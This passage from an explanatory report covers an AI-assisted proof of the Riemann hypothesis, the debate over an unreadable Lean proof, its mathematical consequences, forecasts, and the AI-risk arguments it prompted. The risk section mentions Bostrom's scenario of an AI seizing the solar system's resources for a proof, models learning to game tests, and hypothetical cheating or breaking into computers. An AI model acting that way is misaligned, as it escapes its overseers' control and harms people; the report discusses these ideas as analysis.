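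Alpöge can fairly reply that he never saw the Riemann hypothesis as just a benchmark, and that he has promised to explain the proof. Mathematicians can already read the Euler paper from the same day.

Still, Calegari read the Remark as "a paean to Claude", and such praise helps Anthropic whatever Alpöge's motives were. The release therefore only partly answered the complaint about benchmarks. It had not yet answered the complaint about understanding, though Alpöge and others had started work on that.

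### Is a proof that nobody can read an achievement?

Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* describes a Harvard workshop in October 2024 where a group of mathematicians agreed that it made no difference whether a person or a computer solved their favourite problem, because they just wanted to read the proof. When the reporter asked whether this included the Riemann hypothesis, they seemed slightly less enthusiastic. Two years later, a computer had helped to solve it, but they still had no proof they could read.

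De Toffoli and Duede make the philosophical case against calling this a triumph in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They define a proof as something people can share, understand and, most importantly, gain insight from. They point out that published proofs often have gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes, and rely on what the reader already knows. An expert who sees why such a proof works can usually repair it. Alpöge's Lean code has no gaps, but an expert who reads it learns very little about why the theorem is true.

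Other mathematicians accept the code as a proof and say that most of the work is still to come. Andrew Sutherland, who had compiled the code himself, told Scientific American that it was "an historic moment". According to a summary by Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the result to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but thought distilling the ideas would take years. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

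A reader of Calegari's blog objected that mathematicians have long accepted the classification of finite simple groups, though nobody understands its full proof. That proof runs to thousands of pages by many authors. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because somebody understood each part of the classification when they wrote it, while no person understood some parts of the Riemann proof when Alpöge released it.

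De Toffoli and Duede's definition describes well what mathematicians usually hope to get from a proof. But "empty" is too strong for this proof, because people can use a theorem without knowing why it is true. Many published results assume RH or GRH, and some became unconditional on 20 November.

Some mathematicians considered the event's place in history. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had called 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), he considered whether 20 November deserved that description instead. Kit Yates, a British mathematician and writer, suggested in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that this might be mathematics' "Move 37", a move that the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in the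 board game Go in 2016. Professional players first thought the move was a mistake and later admired it.

The comparison flatters the proof a little for now, since Go players soon worked out why the move was good.

### Who should explain it?

Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari, who quotes the remark, disagrees. He asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash and thinks Conrad's view belongs to an earlier time.

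Conrad's position has more merit than this reply allows. By tradition, the person who announces a theorem has to answer questions about it, and that duty stops people from leaving the hard work to others. If anyone with a powerful model can publish code and collect the credit, specialists may have to spend years explaining results for which someone else is famous. Alpöge could also have kept the proof and waited until he understood more.

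But a delay would also have caused problems. The proof draws on so many parts of number theory that Alpöge would have needed help from specialists, who could not have helped without seeing it. Other people would have kept trying to prove a theorem that he already knew to be true. Calegari excuses the early release for another reason. He thinks Alpöge is not claiming intellectual credit for the proof in the traditional sense, so he has not taken anything from those who will explain it.

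Many people are sharing the job. Rubinstein is writing his working guide, and number theorists such as Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano were soon discussing what the new ideas might make possible. Plus Maths reported that Jack Thorne's Cambridge talk on 1 December "nearly burst the lecture theatre", and called the proof one of the biggest achievements, or "shocks", of AI-assisted mathematics.

An earlier case suggests that experts can explain such a proof quickly. OpenAI released its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had explained it by 19 October. One mathematician called the implications "staggering". Those experts had a written paper to start from, however, whereas those who want to explain Alpöge's proof have a four-page note and Lean code.

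### Masullo's manuscript

For months, Conrad had been reading another proposed proof of GRH, the 940-page *The Music of the Primes*, by his former student Alessandro Masullo, who finished his doctorate in 2019. Masullo said the proof took 12 years, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026).

The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and show it to more people before announcing it. Alpöge's release changed that. At 1:18 p.m. New York time on 20 November, about an hour after Tao's post on the three other proofs, Ravi Vakil put the draft on his blog. Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, was about to chair a long meeting of the society. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) he wrote that Conrad had given extensive feedback, that the proof was "so far looking good", and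 that it was "all human, with no AI". He asked people to check it, formalize it and fill any small gaps.

Vakil did not explain why the draft could not wait. One likely reason is that it would have been hard to show later that Masullo's ideas were independent of Alpöge's proof. A public copy from the same day shows this for everything in the draft.

According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems in the proof, found with the help of AI models. Calegari also received such analyses but gave them little weight, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. But Masullo himself then acknowledged problems in the proof.

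By then the press was presenting the story as a contest between people and machines. Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) reported that another mathematician might have proved the hypothesis and that, unlike the researcher at Anthropic, he said he had not used AI. Quanta Magazine's headline was "As mathematicians race to verify AI Riemann proof, a human proof emerges".

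Calegari thought Vakil had made a mistake. He did not object to Masullo posting his own work, but he thought a post by the society's president looked like an endorsement. He also thought the post had helped to set up a "battle" between humans and machines in the press, and cited The New York Times as an example. He considers this a false choice, and he would not have picked Masullo's manuscript to represent the human side.

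Calegari's doubts go back to about 2017, when he heard rumours that Masullo claimed to have proved GRH and several other central conjectures, including the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another of the Millennium problems. He has never met Masullo and tells readers to take this with a massive grain of salt. Such rumours are a reason to check a proof carefully, but they don't prove it wrong. Conrad, who knew Masullo's work far better, had thought the draft promising after reading it for months.

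Mowshowitz reported that as of 25 November the manuscript was still unfinished and no one had confirmed the proof. If Masullo can repair it, he may be the first to give a proof of GRH that people can read from beginning to end, though he will not be the first to prove it. Calegari says Masullo would deserve praise for that, or even for ideas rich enough to lead someone else to a new proof.

### What should students aim for?

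Calegari tells his students that the goal of mathematics is to understand, not to be the first to prove something "by button pressing". He agrees with the number theorist Jacob Tsimerman that anyone who wants to prove theorems for personal glory has come to the wrong place, or at the wrong time. He says that those who want to understand things have a great deal to look forward to.

In an interview titled "No More Heroes", a month before the Riemann proof, Tao said that mathematics was moving into an "industrial era" of much larger projects. He found something romantic in the heroic age, when Wiles could work alone for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, and said that some things were being lost. McBurnett, who quotes the interview, compares the change to the one in physics and biology, where some papers now have thousands of authors.

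This advice is hard for students to follow as long as universities usually hire young mathematicians for proving new theorems and give them much less credit for clearly explaining someone else's. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026) argued in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have to rethink how they reward expertise and decide which questions and answers matter, with people back at the centre.

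The current system is also becoming easier to cheat. About half of new mathematics papers disclose some use of AI, but Johannes Schmitt, a co-author of the Leiden Declaration, told Quanta Magazine that some authors hide their use of it. He has seen long, technical manuscripts by people working outside their field that show the typical signs of bad AI writing. A hiring committee that counts such papers learns little about what the candidate knows.

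Some people doubt that there will be much left for students to do. The technology writer Alberto Romero joked in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that "clickbaiters enjoy a field day" while "mathematicians witness a field die". De Toffoli and Duede also mention the fear that people may no longer need human mathematicians, but conclude that mathematics is safe because the AI proofs have not given anyone insight.

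That conclusion depends on AI remaining bad at explanation, and the Riemann proof already gives some reason to doubt that it will. Rubinstein wrote his guide with three AI systems, and Claude wrote the documentation for the shorter Lean version. A student who takes up explanation because AI is bad at it may be disappointed within a few years. Calegari's advice is safer, because even with a good explanation a person still has to do the work of understanding a theorem, though it doesn't address who would pay the student for that work.

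### Theorems that had assumed RH or GRH

For decades, mathematicians had published theorems that begin "Assume the Riemann hypothesis". Alpöge's proof makes those theorems unconditional without further work. The practical effect varies a good deal from theorem to theorem.

For the primes themselves, the gain is a firm guarantee. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if RH is true, then

|π(x) − Li(x)| < √x log x / (8π)

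for every x from 2,657 upwards. When x is a trillion, the right-hand side is about 1.1 million. The actual error there is 38,263, so the bound is generous, but it now holds for every larger x too, including those far beyond the reach of any computer.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes some recent work less important, including a 2024 result by Larry Guth and James Maynard that limits how many nontrivial zeros of the zeta function can lie off the critical line (covered in Quanta Magazine's *‘Sensational’ Proof Delivers New Insights Into Prime Numbers*). None do, so their limit no longer adds anything for the zeta function, although the method may still be useful for other functions.

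A test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976 needs GRH. The simplest case is an odd number n that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. If n is prime, then for every a from 1 to n − 1,

a^((n−1)/2)

leaves remainder 1 or n − 1 when divided by n. Take n = 2,047, which is 23 × 89. With a = 2 the remainder is 1, so 2,047 looks like a prime. With a = 3 the remainder is 1,565, which proves that it isn't one.

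The difficulty is knowing how many values of a to try before declaring n prime. Eric Bach proved that if GRH is true, trying every a up to 2(log n)² is enough. That limit is 116 for n = 2,047 and about 950,000 for a number of 300 digits. Miller's method is now a proven test, and for very large numbers it is faster in theory than the test that Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found in 2002 without assuming any unproven conjecture. Most software will not change, because it tries random values of a instead. Each random value has at least a three in four chance of exposing a composite number, so after 40 of them the chance of a mistake is below one in 10^24.

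The proof also shows that a list Leonhard Euler began in the eighteenth century, of what he called "convenient" numbers, is complete. These are the positive whole numbers that can't be written as ab + bc + ca, where a, b and c are different positive whole numbers. For example, 11 isn't convenient, because it equals 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 1. There are 65 known convenient numbers, and the largest is 1,848. In 1973 Peter Weinberger proved that at most two more could exist, and none if GRH is true.

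For results like these, it matters that the checks covered GRH. According to Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), the Lean groups had certified only the statement of RH by 26 November. But the archive's theorems on GRH passed the same tests.

Other theorems are still conditional. The decimal expansion of 1/7, 0.142857142857…, repeats every six digits, the longest possible period for a fraction with denominator 7. Emil Artin's conjecture on primitive roots implies that 1/p has the longest possible period, p − 1, for infinitely many primes p. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967 on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis holds for the Dedekind zeta functions of certain number fields generated by roots of 10 and roots of 1. GRH for Dirichlet L-functions does not cover most of these fields, so Hooley's theorem will remain conditional until someone proves the extended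 Riemann hypothesis.

### Why the proof does not break encryption

RSA, a common encryption method, uses a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Splitting 2,047 into 23 and 89 is easy, but a typical RSA number has 617 digits, and its two prime factors have about 309 digits each.

The Riemann hypothesis describes how evenly the primes are spread. This does not help an attacker work out which two primes someone multiplied together.

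A proof also gives attackers nothing they could not have used before. If a fast factoring method had worked only when RH is true, they could have tried it without a proof and checked the factors by multiplying them.

Many websites and phones use encryption based on elliptic curves over finite fields, which have a Riemann hypothesis of their own. Hasse proved it in the 1930s, about half a century before Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed the curves for encryption. His theorem did not make the encryption insecure, and designers use it when they count the points on a curve to check that it is a safe choice.

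The new mathematics in Alpöge's proof could conceivably help someone find a faster way to factor numbers, but nothing in the explanations published so far points to one.

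## What did the proofs change in views about AI progress and risk?

Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. According to Häggström, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was still 2035 days before the release. The surprise led some people to expect dangerous AI much sooner, while others thought the proof showed little about AI outside mathematics.

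Most of this discussion was about the Riemann proof. Williams thought the new Navier–Stokes proof would have been huge news if the Riemann proof had not come out the same day.

### When did forecasters expect a proof?

Metaculus estimates made earlier predicted even later dates. One from July 2025 appears on the page of a related question, *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (casens, 2021). Another, from November 2025, belongs to a separate question about the remaining Millennium problems.

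| Date of forecast | Who made it | Expected date of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 65 Metaculus forecasters | April 2044 |
| November 2025 | 21 Metaculus forecasters, on the separate question | December 2059 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | The 2040s |
| About October 2026 | Terence Tao | 2050 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus forecasters | 2035 |

The two dates from 2025 are more than 15 years apart, so these forecasts were imprecise. The July 2025 forecast also gave a one in four chance of a proof before mid-2030.

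Mowshowitz, who collected reactions to the proof, notes that many Metaculus users rarely update their predictions. He thinks the real expectation in November was somewhat earlier than 2035, but still far from 2026. If a proof had been equally likely every year, a median nine years away would imply a chance of about 7% a year, and just under 1% for the last six weeks of 2026.

Forecasts about the Millennium problems in general were also too cautious. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. The 277 experts answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, according to the panel's report on that round (LEAP, 2025). OpenAI's agents finished their Navier–Stokes proof about a year later. Even so, superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records)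 gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, Williams reports.

People who bet on the question did no better. In June 2026, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave a 42% chance that an AI program would settle the Riemann hypothesis before 2035, according to Coinrithm, a site that lists market prices. In a tiny market from February, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, traders put 75% on no proof, 3% on AI alone and 20% on a collaboration between people and AI, which is how the proof came about.

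Claude was wrong too. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, posted a prediction in which Claude gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Alpöge's timeline covers 41 days. Claude later reviewed the mistake and concluded that it should have taken the question itself as a hint that someone might already have a proof.

After the release, Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and technology, noted that the odds on real-money markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 had risen from 5% to more than 50% in a week. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low. He also thought 16% was too high for a verified answer in the 37 days left in 2026.

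A single surprise can reasonably change someone's mind a great deal. Suppose a person gives a "fast" view of AI a 10% chance of being right and a "slow" view a 90% chance. Suppose also that a proof by the end of 2026 had a 20% chance if the fast view was right and a 1% chance if the slow view was. After the proof, the person should give the fast view a 69% chance. But the fast view could be about mathematics alone or about AI research as well, and the dispute over risk is largely about which of these the proof supports.

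### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, posted his reaction on the day of the release. Mowshowitz quotes the post in full. Its argument has five steps:

1. Over three decades, people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the result that would warn of dangerously advanced AI.
2. Now that AI has proved it, one can no longer suppose that AI is only picking off famous problems that happen to suit it.
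3. The methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test.
4. Making better AI is something one can test.
5. AI could therefore soon speed up its own development, and a threat of human extinction could follow with little warning.

Yudkowsky compared the proof to a company's announcement that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. A weapon needs about 90%, so the company's uranium is not an immediate danger. But natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235, and enriching it to 15% takes more than four fifths of the work of reaching 90%. Engineers know exactly what work remains for uranium, but nobody knows this for AI. The comparison therefore explains Yudkowsky's fear but is not evidence for it.

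### Who had named the Riemann hypothesis as a warning?

In October 2024, two years before he checked the proof, Andrew Sutherland told a Scientific American reporter at the Harvard workshop that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet". He added that mathematicians' jobs would then be "the least of our problems". He made the remark over coffee, but it was clear, and he is an expert in the field.

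Yudkowsky had also named it himself in an earlier post, which Snider (2026) links to in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*. The timestamp encoded in the address of Yudkowsky's post is 22 December 2024.

As Williams recalls, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the Riemann hypothesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to show how a harmless goal could lead to disaster. In his scenario, someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis, and it turns the solar system into computing hardware to help with the task. Bostrom was not proposing the proof as a test of whether AI had become dangerous.

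Häggström thought a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander contained another example, but when he checked, he found that Alexander had written about P versus NP instead.

So at least two people named the problem in advance, but these examples do not go back three decades, and the problem was not the only candidate. It matters more for Yudkowsky's argument that people chose the problem before they knew AI would solve it, because this makes it much less likely that the problem only looks important in hindsight.

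There is still some selection effect, however. Anthropic tried the Riemann hypothesis in August, and OpenAI set its model to work on all the open Millennium problems in September. When companies try many famous problems, they will tend to solve first the ones that best suit their models.

### Does skill at proofs carry over to AI research?

Proofs are unusually easy to test because Lean can check any number of attempts without a person reading them, and an AI company can train its models on the results. Anthropic has not said how it trained the model Alpöge used, so Yudkowsky's third step relies on a plausible guess about the method.

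Parts of AI research also have clear tests. A researcher can measure whether a program runs faster, or whether a new training method produces a better model with the same amount of computing. But a realistic test of a training method can take weeks and be very expensive, and a model can learn to score well on a test without getting better at what its developers wanted. Other questions have no decisive test, such as which line of research to pursue or whether a model would behave safely in a new situation.

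Häggström is alarmed because he thinks AI research takes skills similar to those used in mathematics, and also in software engineering and cybersecurity, where AI made great progress over the same year. He expects that within months the best systems could be good enough at AI research to start a spiral in which each generation helps build a better one. He considers the future of his own profession, mathematics, "small potatoes" by comparison.

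Williams is less sure. He agrees that proving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical work of improving AI models, but he thinks this kind of intelligence might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. AI might then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

The Riemann work offers a little evidence for each side. In October, Alpöge and Claude had no program that could check whether a half-finished idea was worth pursuing. If Alpöge's account is right, Claude still made a good judgement by suggesting how long the chain of theta lifts should be, well before there was a proof to check. But Alpöge could not get a readable explanation out of the system, and no machine can reliably check whether an explanation is clear.

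Some of those who drew a smaller conclusion stress Alpöge's guidance. If the proof needed a specialist to choose the direction, as Quanta Magazine concluded, it does not show that AI can do such research alone. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the proof shows full autonomy, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, because AI companies employ many experts who could guide a model in AI research as Alpöge did in number theory. AI could greatly speed up their work long before it could replace them.

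Another reply is that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than people thought. Nate Soares, who also warns about superhuman AI, accepted this but answered that radically more efficient AI algorithms might turn out to be "easier than expected" too. His answer doesn't show that such algorithms exist, but experts had misjudged how soon AI would solve the most famous problem in mathematics, so their confidence that a breakthrough in AI research is far away deserves less weight.

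De Toffoli and Duede's complaint that the proof gives people no insight barely affects the argument about risk, because a company can use a better training algorithm even if no one understands why it works.

### Could the proof be good news for safety?

Snider accepts that the proof makes powerful AI likely to arrive sooner, but does not think it makes a catastrophe more likely. He gives three main reasons:

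- AI became superhuman at research before it could act independently in the world at large. Snider calls this order lucky, since companies were trying to develop both abilities.
- Some researchers had feared that AI's abilities would suddenly spread to new areas while its good behaviour did not. Snider thinks this has not happened. In his view, people can trust Claude to work unsupervised on their computers for weeks.
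- A model that can get through 175,000 files of Lean might be able to do the same for safety research, such as working out what the billions of internal features of an AI model do.

Snider says that Claude did not give up, steer Alpöge towards an easier problem or break into a university's computers to look for a solution. But his evidence is mostly that no such story appeared in the news. Without transcripts of the work, outsiders cannot see how Claude behaved. The Remark also describes two partners working closely together, so the work did not test how Claude behaves over weeks without supervision.

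The third reason has the same problem as Yudkowsky's argument. A model that tried to cheat on the Riemann proof would have had to get past several kernels, but safety researchers have no comparable way to check that a model is safe. If AI's success depends on having a reliable test, AI may speed up work on making models more capable before it speeds up work on making them safe. That would be bad even if every system so far had behaved well.

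A commenter posting as Random Developer replied to Snider that whether the proof is good news depends on how hard the safety problem is. If it is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis, the proof is excellent news. If it is much harder, or has no solution, an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could help build more powerful systems without being able to make them safe. The commenter leaned towards the pessimistic view but admitted that this was an intuition, not an argument.

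### What have the AI companies said?

The companies have said little about what the November proofs mean for AI development. Anthropic's clearest statement on the subject dates from August, when Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) called that result "the latest example of the speed of progress" in Anthropic's models' mathematical abilities, but did not mention AI research or risk.

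Alpöge went further in the Remark, writing that what he saw during the work was "one dawn across science of something far greater". He was speaking for himself, not for the company.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, was more cautious that summer. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes him as saying, "We still haven't solved math". He said that OpenAI's model Astra was not building new branches of mathematics. Claude's proof three months later does not clearly contradict him. It solved an old problem, and people can't tell whether it contains the beginnings of a new branch until they understand the argument.
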